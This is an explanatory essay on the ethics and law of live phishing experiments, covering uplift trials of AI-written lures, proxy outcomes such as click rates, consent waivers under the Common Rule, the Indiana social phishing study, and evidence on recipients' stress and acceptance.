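# Ethical and legal limits on live phishing experiments, and the substitute outcomes researchers measure instead

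## What a live phishing experiment is meant to measure

Phishing is a type of fraud in which somebody sends a message while posing as a trusted party, such as a bank, an employer or a delivery firm, to obtain a password, a payment or access to a computer. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists eight definitions of *phishing* from government documents. Most describe tricking people into giving up sensitive information, and one adds that the perpetrator "masquerades as a legitimate business or reputable person". Phishers usually use email, but they also use text messages, phone calls and QR codes.

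A lure is the deceptive message, including the link or request it carries. *SoK*, a survey of research on AI-written phishing by Chen, Wu and colleagues, breaks a typical lure into a false story or identity, an action for the reader to take, a cue that presses the reader to comply, and something that makes the action possible, usually a link. Its example is a notice that a payment account is suspended and that the reader has thirty minutes to verify it. A generic lure like this can go unchanged to thousands of people. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient using information about that person, such as a talk she gave last month.

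Tailoring a phishing email to its recipient used to take attackers time, which limited how many people were worth targeting. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made it cheap. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, put the cost of personalising one email at about $0.03. But a low price doesn't show that the emails work, which depends on what people do when they receive one. The most direct way to find out is a live phishing experiment, in which researchers send lures to real people's ordinary inboxes without telling them which messages are part of the study.

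### The ideal experiment

Much of the worry about AI and crime concerns novices, meaning people with no training or experience in phishing or social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). Practised fraudsters can already write good lures, so researchers want to know whether an AI system lets novices do the same. They measure this as uplift, which is the difference between what a person can achieve with AI assistance and what the same kind of person can achieve without it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. Nearly all of those studies were randomised controlled trials (RCTs), which assign access to the AI at random.

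If ethics and law were no obstacle, the trial for phishing would run roughly as follows.

1. The researcher recruits several hundred novices, having written down beforehand what counts as one.
2. A random draw gives half of them an AI system. The other half get ordinary internet access and no AI.
3. Every novice receives the same brief, the same amount of time and a list of targets drawn at random from one population, and writes lures.
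4. The researcher sends the lures to the targets, who know nothing of the study, through whatever spam filters they happen to have.
5. After a fixed period, say thirty days, the researcher counts the harm: money gone and accounts taken over.

Researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without AI because they cannot observe the same novice in both conditions at once. They have to use one group to estimate how the other would have done. If novices chose for themselves, the keener and more technical ones would probably pick the AI, and researchers would mistake their skill for the AI's effect.

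The tools the comparison group may use matter just as much, because uplift is measured relative to that group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that the comparison group commonly has basic internet access. It adds that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can open a commercial chatbot at home. A "no AI" group may therefore be using some AI, which would make the measured uplift too small.

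In symbols, the experiment estimates

uplift = P(harm | AI) − P(harm | no AI)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". "Harm" is the event that one lure, sent to one randomly chosen member of the target population, causes that person to lose money or control of an account within the thirty days. "AI" means that the lure's writer was in the group with access to the system, even if the writer made little use of it. "No AI" means that the writer was in the group without access, but came from the same pool of novices and had the same brief and the same amount of time. If 5 lures in 1,000 do harm in the AI group and 2 in 1,000 do in the other, uplift is 0.003, or three extra victims per thousand lures.

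The formula can give a negative result, since a novice might accept bad advice from the system and write a worse lure than he would have alone. The term "uplift" has stuck even though Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer for this reason, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers "treatment effect", which presumes no direction.

The formula also measures harm per lure, so it ignores volume. A novice with AI may write forty lures in the hour another novice takes to write four. A researcher who wants to account for volume can redefine the event whose probability is measured, for example as a novice harming at least one person within a week. Both definitions are legitimate, but they can give very different results for the same AI system, so a result means little unless the reader knows which one the researcher used.

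Because harm is this rare, the experiment would have to be large. To distinguish a rate of 5 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the researcher would need about 6,100 lures in each group, and more in practice, because lures by the same novice resemble one another. At those rates, about 43 recipients would lose money or an account. Careful conduct could not prevent these losses, because they are what the researcher is counting. The researcher could stop each attack just before the loss, but would then be measuring a different outcome.

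### Where the experiment meets restrictions

The first conflict arises when researchers send the phishing messages, because the recipients have not consented and asking them beforehand would spoil the measurement. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of AI-written spear phishing, avoided this problem by showing people simulated messages in a survey and telling them that an AI had written them. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of phishing training inside a company, the researchers did not announce the study to staff because they expected an announcement to change how people behaved. They therefore needed a waiver of consent, which is permission from an ethics review board to study people without first obtaining their full informed consent.

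Deception raises a separate difficulty, because a person can agree to take part in a study and still be misled about its purpose. A realistic lure also needs a plausible sender, so researchers often use the name of a bank or public body that has no part in the research. This makes fraud and impersonation law relevant.

Data protection is a concern both when the researcher gathers facts about a recipient to tailor a lure and when a server records who clicked. Czybik and colleagues ran web searches on the email addresses of university staff to write their spear phishing messages. They did this as part of the university's own awareness training, in coordination with its data protection office, security team and administration.

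The last restriction is that a successful attack would harm the recipients. Studies in real workplaces therefore stop before that harm occurs. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) covered 14,733 employees of one company, which did not record the passwords people typed into its simulated phishing pages or check whether those passwords were correct.

Each restriction leads researchers to a design that loses part of the ideal experiment. An employer or university can authorise simulated phishing against its own staff or students, but the researcher then counts clicks or form entries instead of the losses the ideal experiment would count. Volunteers can agree to receive emails under a cover story, but they have then consented to only part of what happens. If deception is ruled out, researchers can tell participants that the messages may be phishing and ask them to rate the messages or say what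 they would do. Simulated targets, such as AI models playing the recipient, expose nobody to a lure, but their responses are also simulated. Laboratory tasks can still compare novices with and without AI, but judges score the lures, which are never sent to targets.

### How a proxy outcome can fail

Clicks, ratings and judges' scores are proxy outcomes, which researchers measure when they are not allowed to cause the harm they want to study or cannot observe it. A proxy can mislead because it measures something other than that harm, because measuring it changes how people behave, or because the result holds only for the people and setting studied.

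Counting clicks can misrepresent whether a phishing attack succeeded. A woman who gets a text message about an undelivered parcel might tap the link, see a form asking for her card number, and close the page. A study that counts clicks records a success for the attacker, though she has lost nothing. The same study records a failure if her neighbour ignores the link but rings the phone number underneath it and reads out his card details. Methodologists call this poor construct validity, meaning that the measure does not capture what it is supposed to represent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses the phrase "a credible answer to the wrong question" for a sound causal estimate on a badly chosen outcome.

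Czybik and colleagues note that real attackers may want credentials or a way to install malware, whereas their own study measures initial engagement through the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link. Among the staff they sent messages to, 10.0% clicked on AI-written spear phishing and 3.9% on generic lures. This is strong evidence about clicks, but harm differs in the same proportion only if a click is equally likely to lead to a loss after either kind of lure. If, hypothetically, one in twenty people who clicked on a personalised message lost money, and one in eight who clicked on a generic one did, each kind of lure would cause losses for about 0.5% of recipients. Click rates could equally understate the difference in harm, if readers who trust a personal message also trust the page it links to.

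People who know they are in a phishing study may check details, such as the sender's address, that they would overlook on a busy day. *The design of phishing studies* (Parsons, McCormac and colleagues, 2015) tested this by giving 117 people a role-play task with phishing and genuine emails and telling only half of them what the study was about. The informed half were significantly better at telling the two apart. The student participants in *Falling for Phishing* (2021) knew the subject from the start, and the researchers expected them to be much more vigilant than in ordinary life. Role-play may alter behaviour even when nobody mentions phishing, so *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) followed a role-play test with a real email that participants did not know to expect.

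How much this matters for uplift is less clear. If a warning made everybody more careful by the same proportion, it would shrink the difference between AI-written and other lures without reversing it. But warned readers may look for spelling mistakes and clumsy phrasing, which AI removes and a hurried reader might never have noticed. In that case a disclosed study would exaggerate what AI adds. The direction of this error is a guess, and it probably varies with the kind of lure. Awareness also affects the novices, who will almost always know whether they have an AI system. Paskov and colleagues report that this often makes blinding participants infeasible, so a measured effect may partly reflect what people expect the AI to do for them.

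External validity is the extent to which a result applies to people and situations outside the study. If a student who joined a study for a gift card clicks on an email about a research post, that reveals little about how a retired man would respond to a message from the tax office. Two of the best-known experiments on AI phishing show how much this can matter. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 volunteers in and around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Of the volunteers sent fully AI-written spear phishing, 54% clicked, against 12% for ordinary phishing emails, a gap of 42 percentage points. Among the university staff whom Czybik and colleagues studied, the gap was about 6 points.

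Even the comparison with human writers comes out differently, as the table shows.

| Share of recipients who clicked | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic lures | 12% | 3.9% |
| AI-written spear phishing | 54% | 10.0% |
| Human-written spear phishing | 54% | 24.2% |

A reader of the first study would conclude that AI had caught up with human experts, and a reader of the second that it was well behind. The volunteers had supplied their affiliation and field of work, which helped the AI find the right person online, but for the staff it had only an email address to start from. Heiding and colleagues mainly used commercial models, while Czybik and colleagues ran open ones on their own machines. Both sets of figures may well be right for their own setting, but we can't tell from the two studies which of these differences mattered.

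The choice of who writes the lures also limits what a result can show. Criminals do not volunteer for these experiments, so students or professionals take their place, and Paskov and colleagues warn that these substitutes differ from real attackers in their motives, incentives and constraints. A fraudster can keep sending lures after repeated failures, whereas a paid participant stops when the session ends. The task is also narrower than the crime. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said of misuse studies in general that finding no uplift along the one route tested does not rule it out along others.

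## Ethics review and research without consent

Researchers at American universities usually need an ethics review board's approval to phish people without their consent. The board works under the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with human participants. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) requires a board to have at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no other link to the institution. Unless a study qualifies for a quicker procedure, a majority of the members present at a meeting must approve it.

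The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so research that a private company funds itself can fall outside it. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. An employer who phishes staff purely to train them is therefore not doing research, but a scientist who sends the same emails to publish the results is. The recipients become human subjects because the scientist communicates with them and studies how they respond.

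Since asking the recipients beforehand would give the lure away, the researcher asks the board to waive consent altogether.

### The five conditions for a waiver

Section 46.116(f) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) sets five conditions, and the board must find and document that a study meets all of them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) mentions three in its summary: minimal risk, no adverse effect on people's rights and welfare, and research that would be impracticable without the waiver. The other two concern identifiable data and what people are told afterwards, and both matter a good deal for phishing studies.

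Suppose a university team wants to know whether AI-written lures work better than human-written ones. It plans to send one email, in the library's name, to each of 2,000 adult students at its own university, randomly assigning each student one kind of lure. The link leads to a copy of the library's login page, which records only that a student typed something and discards the text. Two weeks later, the team writes to all 2,000 students to explain the experiment.

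The study must involve no more than minimal risk, meaning that the likelihood and size of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. The team can point out that students get phishing emails all the time and that this one cannot take money from anyone's account. It might cause embarrassment, some worry and perhaps an hour spent changing passwords, which a board could reasonably call minimal. The same argument does not cover real losses. Criminals cause them every day, but losing a month's rent to fraud is not an ordinary part of a person's daily life. This condition alone therefore rules out the ideal experiment, which counts such losses. A waiver can cover a study that follows students as far as the login page, but probably not one that goes further.

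In its policy *Waiver or alteration of informed consent and HIPAA authorization*, the University of Nebraska Medical Center interprets "daily life" in the minimal-risk standard as the life of the average person in the general population, not that of the subject. Under that interpretation, a research team could not justify a harsher lure by sending it to security staff who handle phishing all day. But the standard also doesn't account for a student who lost her savings to a scam last year and would find even a mild lure distressing.

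William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* adds a requirement that deception not raise the risks beyond what participants would have accepted had they known everything. Most students would probably accept a fake notice about an overdue book, but far fewer would accept one saying they had lost their scholarship, even though the linked login page is equally harmless in both cases. A board therefore needs to read the lures as well as the data plan, which is difficult if an AI system will write 1,000 lures after the board has met.

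Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, set a stricter standard than the Common Rule. They would allow no risk to participants, and would want participants or their representatives to be able to verify this. They also want the measured success rate to match that of a real attack, and they acknowledge that the two demands are in tension.

The research must also be impracticable without the waiver. The team argues that warned students read their email differently, as the informed participants did in the role-play experiment by Parsons and colleagues. A sceptical board member could reply that asking 2,000 students for consent is feasible, even if it would spoil the results. Some research ethicists agree, holding that if asking for consent would make a study invalid, this reduces the study's social value but doesn't show it to be impracticable. Applied strictly,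 their reading would end live phishing experiments, because avoiding spoiled results is the main reason for not asking.

A board that rejects the strict reading can still ask whether a study with consent would answer the same question. If the team only wants to know which lures people find more convincing, it can show the lures to volunteers, but it probably needs the waiver to learn how many busy students will type in a password.

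The 2018 revision of the Common Rule added the condition on identifiable data. A researcher who uses identifiable private information must show that the study could not practicably be done with the information in any other form. "Private information" includes behaviour in settings where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them, and a student alone with her inbox seems a clear case. The team needs email addresses to send the lures, but to compare the two kinds of lure it needs only the number of students in each group who clicked and typed. It could put a random code in each link, store the list matching codes to names separately, and delete that list early. If a board asks why the team needs the list at all, one good answer is that the team could not otherwise remove the data of a student who asks to withdraw.

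The waiver must not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. These rights cannot include the right to decide whether to take part in research, because then no waiver could ever pass. Advisers to the US Department of Health and Human Services gave two examples in a letter (HHS, 2008). In the first, a project's use of student records would violate students' rights under FERPA, the federal law on education records, so a board could not waive consent. The second concerned research on placentas, which have a special meaning in some cultures, so a community might see a waiver as an injury to its members. The first example means that the phishing team should not use grades or course lists from the university's files to tailor lures. Welfare also depends on who sees the results. A student who falls for a lure may be harmed if her department hears of it, but not if the result stays with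 the team.

Finally, the researcher must give subjects "additional pertinent information after participation" when appropriate. Northeastern University's *Waiver or alteration of informed consent* (2023) says this is meant to require debriefing in deception research. The team's letter to all 2,000 students would meet that requirement. But "appropriate" leaves a board some discretion, and researchers have tried to use it. The CAIDA blog, which covers internet research, quotes Finn and Jakobsson asking whether debriefing is appropriate at all in a naturalistic phishing study, and calls their position questionable. They doubt it is appropriate partly because debriefing can itself cause distress.

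Under the same five conditions, the regulations also allow a board to alter consent rather than waive it. In an alteration, people agree to take part, but the researcher omits or changes some of what they would normally be told, such as the study's real purpose. Studies that recruit volunteers under a cover story use this option. A board cannot use an alteration to remove the general requirements for consent, including that people have enough opportunity to consider whether to participate. A live phishing experiment gives people no such opportunity, so it needs a full waiver.

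### Why the exemption for benign interventions does not help

The 2018 revision also exempted some low-risk experiments from most of the Common Rule's requirements. The exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults. These must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think people will find them offensive or embarrassing. The examples in the Code of Federal Regulations include playing an online game and solving puzzles under different levels of noise. A single email that leads to a harmless web page might seem to qualify too.

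The US exemption for benign behavioral interventions doesn't cover phishing experiments run without consent, because participants must agree beforehand to the intervention and to the collection of information. If the study deceives them about its nature or purpose, they must also have agreed to take part after being told that they would be misled or kept unaware. In guidance from HHS (2017), the department's advisers concluded that only a "knowing participant" qualifies. They gave the example of researchers who change the timing of a pedestrian crossing signal and film how people respond. That study, which is similar in structure to a phishing experiment, cannot use the exemption unless the pedestrians agreed in advance.

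The advisers did accept a deceptive study of restaurant tipping. Customers who phone to book a table agree to fill in a survey after the meal, and the researchers tell them that some aspects of the study will be revealed only at the end. A phishing researcher could similarly recruit volunteers and warn them that the study involves some deception. The exemption might still not apply if the deception could distress them. The advisers rejected a simulated dating app in which a member of the research team turns down every student. The students had agreed to be deceived, but the advisers expected many to feel shame and humiliation. People who discover that they have typed their password into a fake page may feel much the same.

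### The Indiana University experiment

In April 2005, before the present conditions applied, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues phished students at Indiana University to test whether a lure works better when it seems to come from a friend. They published the results as *Social Phishing* (2007). By their account, it was the first study to establish a baseline success rate for individual phishing attacks.

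The researchers collected lists of friends from social network sites and matched them against the university's address book, because the board's approval covered only the university's students. They sent students aged 18 to 24 an email that appeared to come from a friend. A control group got the same message from a fictitious stranger with a university address. A link in the email led to a site outside the university's domain that asked for the student's university username and password. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the student entered valid credentials, which they checked through the university's login service and did not store.

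| Apparent sender | Students targeted | Entered valid credentials | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 94 | 15 (16%) | 9–23% |
| Friend | 487 | 349 (72%) | 68–76% |

A successful login is a much stronger outcome than a click, but it also took more deception to obtain. Students who logged in saw a false message saying that the server was overloaded and that they should try again later, because the researchers wanted to count how many people would stay fooled. Some came back more than 80 times. The false message wasn't needed to compare friends with strangers, and an ethics board today could well ask the researchers to drop it. The board might also shorten the study, since 70% of the successful logins came in the first twelve hours of an experiment that ran from a Thursday afternoon to a Sunday.

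The board considered two protocols. It exempted the first, for gathering the social network data, from its oversight. The full committee reviewed the second, for the phishing, and waived consent because briefing students beforehand would have affected the outcome. The version of the waiver rule then in force did not yet include the condition on identifiable data. That condition would have been hard to meet for a study whose lures depended on knowing who was friends with whom, although the researchers could have argued that the design was impossible without names.

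The researchers sent phishing emails to 921 students and used the names and email addresses of another 810 as false senders. They then debriefed everyone by email and opened a blog for anonymous comments. The campus support centre received 30 complaints, equal to 1.7% of participants, and seven people asked to leave the study. The blog had 440 posts within three days, most of them supportive, but critics angrily called the study unethical, illegal and fraudulent, and wanted the researchers fired, prosecuted or expelled.

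Jagatic and colleagues describe the number of complaints as small, and it is, but it is a poor measure of how many people minded. Nobody who posted on the study's blog admitted to having fallen for the lure, although hundreds of people had. People who are ashamed of being fooled are unlikely to ring the support centre. It was also hard to complain on the blog, because outsiders came from a technology news site and posted abuse about the students who objected. The researchers shut the blog down after three days.

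Two of the complaints point to weaknesses in the review. Some students felt that the researchers had invaded their privacy by collecting what they had posted online, which was the part of the project the board had exempted. Others were angry because the researchers had sent emails in their names. They heard about the emails from friends, thought a virus had infected their computers, and in some cases may have changed passwords or installed anti-virus software unnecessarily, near the end of term. A board deciding whether researchers may deceive the recipients can easily overlook the people named as senders.

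### The case for phishing people without consent

In *Designing and Conducting Phishing Experiments*, Peter Finn and Markus Jakobsson describe how such studies put review boards in a new situation. Finn, a psychologist at Indiana, had taken part in his board's review of phishing experiments, and Jakobsson had designed and run them. Finn and other defenders of these experiments have since argued more generally that such studies, though they break widely accepted rules on informed consent, can be ethical if researchers minimise the risks, protect confidentiality and privacy, let people opt out before the study begins, and debrief them at the end.

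Defenders of phishing research without consent argue that phishing does great harm and that experts can design better defences if they know how people behave under realistic conditions. If the risk to each recipient is tiny and the knowledge is unavailable by other means, they say, insisting on consent protects recipients from very little and leaves everyone more exposed to criminals. The safeguards are meant to keep the risk tiny and give the people involved some control back. Defenders find social phishing like that in the Indiana study harder to justify, because it involves both the recipient and the impersonated friend without their consent.

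Three of the safeguards are easily compatible with the Common Rule's conditions. The advance opt-out goes beyond those conditions and is the hardest to reconcile with the experiment's purpose. Suppose the university team first writes to its students: "This year we will send some of you simulated phishing emails. Reply if you do not want to take part." The students who opt out are unlikely to be a random selection, because those who read official notices closely and act on them are probably also those who inspect links. The students who stay will also have been warned about the simulated emails.

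An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose 200 of 1,000 students are wary and click on 2% of phishing messages, while the other 800 click on 12%. The true click rate, as a share of messages sent, is 10%. If half of the wary students opt out, the rate among the remaining 900 rises to 10.9%. If the notice also makes everyone who stays a third less likely to click, the rate falls to about 7.3%. In this example the notice distorts the rate more than the opt-outs do, and the two errors partly cancel, which would make them hard to detect.

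Opt-outs do less damage when the aim is to compare two kinds of lure. If the team assigns students at random after the opt-out period closes, the groups are alike and the comparison is fair for the students who remain. The result may still not hold for students who left or for people who have had no warning. Defenders of the opt-out recognise this selection problem and have suggested comparing opt-in with opt-out recruitment to measure it. That comparison is difficult because a researcher who never asks people for consent may know their age and department, but will not know how much they understand about security.

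The more a consent notice helps people decide whether to take part, the more it is likely to change the behavior the researcher measures. A team can reduce this effect by waiting several months before it sends the lures, or by describing the project vaguely as a study of how students use email. Waiting seems a reasonable compromise, but a vague description is worse because students who do not know that the study involves deception have no particular reason to refuse.

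### The objection from autonomy

Some critics argue that people are entitled to decide whether to serve as research subjects, and that a researcher who makes that decision for them wrongs them, however small the risk and even if no harm follows. A neighbour who secretly reads your diary wrongs you in a similar way, even if you never find out. Phishing seems an especially bad case because the researcher deliberately bypasses the recipient's judgement by abusing her trust in a friend or an institution. Debriefing cannot repair this wrong, because students who then withdraw their data, as seven did at Indiana, have still been deceived.

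An opt-out only partly answers the objection, because many people will never read the notice, and their silence does not show that they agree. The critic will therefore want people to opt in, at least to some deception, which again limits the researcher to volunteers.

People already get deceptive emails every day, which helps defenders show that the risk of one more is low, but critics can respond that a criminal's conduct does not permit a university to copy it. Defenders have a better argument in the William & Mary test, which is based on what recipients would have agreed to had they known everything. Researchers can investigate this by describing the study to a separate sample of students and asking whether they would mind receiving the email. If nearly all would accept it, the board has some evidence that it is not overriding anyone's wishes, whereas if a fifth would refuse, it knows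 roughly how many people the study would use against their will and can decide whether the study is worth that. Strict critics will still object that hypothetical consent is not consent. The Common Rule allows waivers despite this objection, which is strongest where a lure exploits a personal relationship or a recipient's fears.

### Where no board decides

Ethics boards were developed for medicine and psychology, and their members may know little about email or networks. The Menlo Report, published by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2012, set out four principles for research on information and communication technology. Three came from the Belmont Report of 1979, the statement of research ethics behind the Common Rule. Respect for persons covers consent, and the Menlo Report extends it to people who are affected by a study but are not its direct subjects. This would include the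 810 Indiana students whose names appeared on emails they had not sent. Beneficence means weighing likely harms against likely benefits and reducing the harms. Justice concerns who bears the burden of research, which should trouble researchers who phish students mainly because students are easy to reach. Under the fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, researchers should check whether their conduct is lawful and be open and accountable about it. The report has no legal force, but it gives computer scientists a common vocabulary for problems that the Common Rule barely addresses.

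Many European institutions have no board that reviews computer science research. A phishing researcher there may instead need the agreement of the data-protection officer and, where the recipients are employees, of the staff council that represents them. Czybik and colleagues, for example, coordinated their study with their university's data protection office. A data-protection officer examines what the researcher collects, on what legal basis and for how long, while a staff council is concerned with surveillance and consequences at work. Both can be demanding, and a staff council may defend employees more firmly than an ethics board would. But neither has the specific job of deciding whether the knowledge gained justifies deceiving people who never agreed to it, so a study can satisfy both without anyone having considered that question.

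Security conferences, where much of this research appears, have begun to ask researchers to address the ethics of their work. USENIX Security required papers for its 2025 meeting to discuss ethics, and for 2026 it required that discussion to consider the different groups the research could affect. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy asks authors whose work involves human subjects to disclose whether an ethics board approved it or waived review, and to explain how they treated the people affected. These rules apply even to researchers in countries where no law would make them justify a phishing study. But a programme committee reads the ethics section only after the recipients have had the emails, and the most it can do then is refuse to publish the results.

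## Deception, debriefing and harm to recipients

A waiver of consent does not settle how far researchers may deceive people or what they owe them afterwards. Psychologists have deceived research participants for decades, and the American Psychological Association (APA) has rules for this in its ethics code. The code binds only APA members, which leaves out most computer scientists, but universities can extend the rules to all researchers. Radford University's *Deception or Incomplete Disclosure in Research* (2024), for instance, repeats them for any researcher who plans to deceive participants. The APA is revising the code, and its task force still had only a draft in August 2026, according to the APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

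### The norms applied to phishing

Under the code, researchers may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception to participants as early as feasible, preferably when their participation ends and no later than the end of data collection, and must let them withdraw their data.

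The search for a method without deception resembles the Common Rule's condition on impracticability, but the demand for value also makes the size of a study an ethical matter. Suppose the university team with the fake library notice sent each kind of lure to only 100 students, and that 10% would click on one kind and 4% on the other. Those rates are close to what Czybik and colleagues found for AI-written spear phishing and generic lures. A standard significance test would miss the difference about six times in ten, so the team would have deceived 200 people and probably learned little. A board that dislikes deception may therefore do better to ask for a larger study rather than a smaller one.

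The rule on distress is harder to apply to a message about a medical test result than to one about an overdue library book. Most students wouldn't be upset by the medical message, but among 2,000 of them, someone may be waiting for a biopsy result. The code doesn't specify whether researchers should consider the typical recipient or the one who would be most distressed. Considering the most distressed seems safer when researchers write to thousands of people whose circumstances they don't know. AI-written spear phishing makes the problem more pressing, because a system that searches the web for personal details may find a funeral notice and use it.

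Debriefing is also harder to time in a live phishing experiment than in a laboratory, where the researcher can explain the deception before the participant leaves the room. If students get the explanation as soon as they click, they may warn others within minutes, and the researcher is then measuring how well warnings spread. The code allows the team to wait until it has finished collecting data, but a student who realises that he typed his password into a strange page may worry until then. The two weeks that the team planned looks too long. Most of the successful logins at Indiana came early, so a team could probably stop after two or three days and lose little data.

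### The dispute over debriefing

Finn and Jakobsson suggest that debriefing, normally considered the remedy for deception, may be the main source of harm in a live phishing experiment. The key passage appears in *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (kc, 2009), a critical post on the CAIDA blog. They argue that if the researcher keeps all personal information secure, the fake attack leaves the recipient no worse off. She clicks, nothing much happens, and she forgets about it. She feels foolish only when a letter arrives explaining that her own university tricked her and that she fell for it. Finn and Jakobsson add that a right to know the truth, though laudable, is not a recognised absolute right.

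Radford University accepts that debriefing may be inappropriate if it would do more harm than the deception did, though its board must then record its reasons. The debriefing standard in the APA's code lets psychologists delay or withhold information for humane reasons if they take steps to reduce the risk of harm, but the code's standard on deception has no such exception.

kc replies that the argument defeats itself. What would upset people is learning that researchers had deceived them, and the proposed solution is to deceive them completely. Under the principle of respect for persons, keeping a recipient ignorant prevents her anger without undoing what the researchers did to her. It also makes her other rights useless, because she can't complain, withdraw her data or refuse the next study if she doesn't know that there was one. The researchers, meanwhile, have an obvious interest in hearing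 no complaints, so they are badly placed to judge that silence is kinder.

Finn and Jakobsson's argument is also hard to apply in practice. It works best for a person who clicked and never noticed anything odd. Someone who clicked, grew suspicious an hour later and spent the evening changing passwords would be relieved to learn that it was an experiment. The researcher usually cannot tell these two people apart, because the server recorded the same click for both.

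The reply from respect seems stronger, but Finn and Jakobsson's worry should affect how researchers write the debriefing letter. They can send everyone the same explanation and give personal results only to those who ask. They can also say how many others were fooled. An Indiana student who learned that most people targeted with a friend's name were fooled too would have less reason to think herself unusually gullible.

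### Evidence on stress and confidence

Researchers argued for years about harm to recipients with little data on how recipients feel. Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Stress*, measured those feelings during an unannounced campaign at a manufacturing company with more than 16,000 employees. In January 2023 each employee received one of three simulated phishing emails. Of these employees, 4,520 (26.8%) clicked and 3,034 (18.0%) used a button to report the email. Those who clicked saw a page that revealed the simulation, gave brief training and invited them to fill in a questionnaire. Those who reported the email saw a congratulatory message with the same invitation.

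The questionnaire asked about stress and about self-efficacy, which here means people's confidence that they can deal with phishing. The company's employees gave these average answers:

| Average answer | Clicked (309 people) | Reported (99 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stress right now (1–10) | 5.40 | 3.39 |
| Stress on an average working day (1–10) | 5.50 | 4.81 |
| Self-efficacy (1–5) | 3.56 | 4.10 |

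People who clicked rated their current stress two points higher than people who reported the email, and Schöps and colleagues conclude that the campaign raised the stress of those who clicked. The second row makes this less clear, because people who clicked rated their current stress at about the level of an ordinary working day, while people who reported the email rated theirs well below their own ordinary level. Much of the gap may therefore come from people's pleasure at having correctly reported the email. When asked directly about change, those who clicked said they felt more stressed than before, but only slightly on average.

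The difference in self-efficacy is even harder to interpret, because people who doubt their ability to spot phishing may be more likely to click in the first place. Schöps and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measurements from before the email. However, 18 of the 196 clickers whose written comments they analysed described a loss of confidence.

Only 5.4% of those who clicked or reported completed the questionnaire. The most upset people may have closed the page, or the angriest may have been the most likely to answer, and some may have suspected that the questionnaire was part of the test. A board has to consider the worst reactions as well as the average, which does not show them. Most of those who commented thought the campaign was effective, but one employee who had clicked wrote that they now felt "worthless within the company".

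In the interviews, one employee described a guilty conscience and a faster pulse after clicking, before it was clear whether the email was real. Another was relieved to learn it was only a simulation. Because everyone who clicked got an explanation immediately, the study cannot separate the stress of learning that one has been fooled from the stress of fearing a real attack. A future campaign could delay the explanation by a day for some randomly chosen people, but researchers would need a good reason to leave them worrying.

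### What people say they would accept

Schechter and Bravo-Lillo surveyed 3,539 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, for *Anticipating Experimental Risks Using Surveys* (2014), a project led from Microsoft Research. They described five real experiments as if researchers were still planning them, and asked whether respondents would want someone they cared about to be included in each one and whether the researchers should be allowed to proceed.

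| Experiment described | Would not want someone they cared about included | Should not proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing students in a friend's name, as at Indiana | 47% | 31% |
| Altering spam to count attempted purchases | 48% | 27% |
| Changing the mood of posts that Facebook users see | 43% | 33% |
| Showing paid online workers a fake password prompt | 28% | 15% |
| Showing paid online workers a fake security warning | 14% | 7% |

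Nearly half of people would keep a friend or relative out of the Indiana study, which casts doubt on whether its recipients would have agreed to take part. But people may be more protective of others than of themselves, and 57% would still have let the researchers proceed, many of them "with caution". The low objection to the last two experiments is also open to some doubt because, as Schechter and Bravo-Lillo point out, their own team had conducted both and written the descriptions.

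The researchers could check one of the survey's forecasts against a real experiment. After the fake-warning experiment, 764 debriefed participants said whether it should go ahead, and about 3% answered "probably not" or "definitely not". The survey's forecast of 7% was close and, if anything, too high. But these participants had chosen to do a paid task, unlike the Indiana students, so the forecast might be less accurate for people who never signed up.

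The written comments were perhaps more useful than the percentages. One respondent predicted that a student whose name appeared on a phishing email would worry and might delete the account, which is similar to what the impersonated students at Indiana experienced. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo have also cancelled a study because of survey answers. They had approval to email victims of password leaks, but an early survey showed that people minded the unsolicited emails more than researchers' use of the leaked passwords.

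In *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues asked 793 people in the UK to judge a campaign planned by an imaginary employer. Prior consent raised acceptance by 0.9 points on a ten-point scale, and a lure promising a pay rise lowered it by about 0.5. Firing the people who clicked lowered it by 3.4. If real recipients feel the same way, a researcher who can't ask for consent can still avoid what recipients mind most by not sharing individual results with their managers.

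### Two lures that went wrong

Tribune Publishing, an American newspaper company, sent its staff simulated phishing emails promising bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000. Schwab and colleagues recount that the emails followed years of layoffs and pay cuts and caused public outrage. Although the link was harmless, the emails harmed people by letting them believe for a moment that they were about to get money they badly needed.

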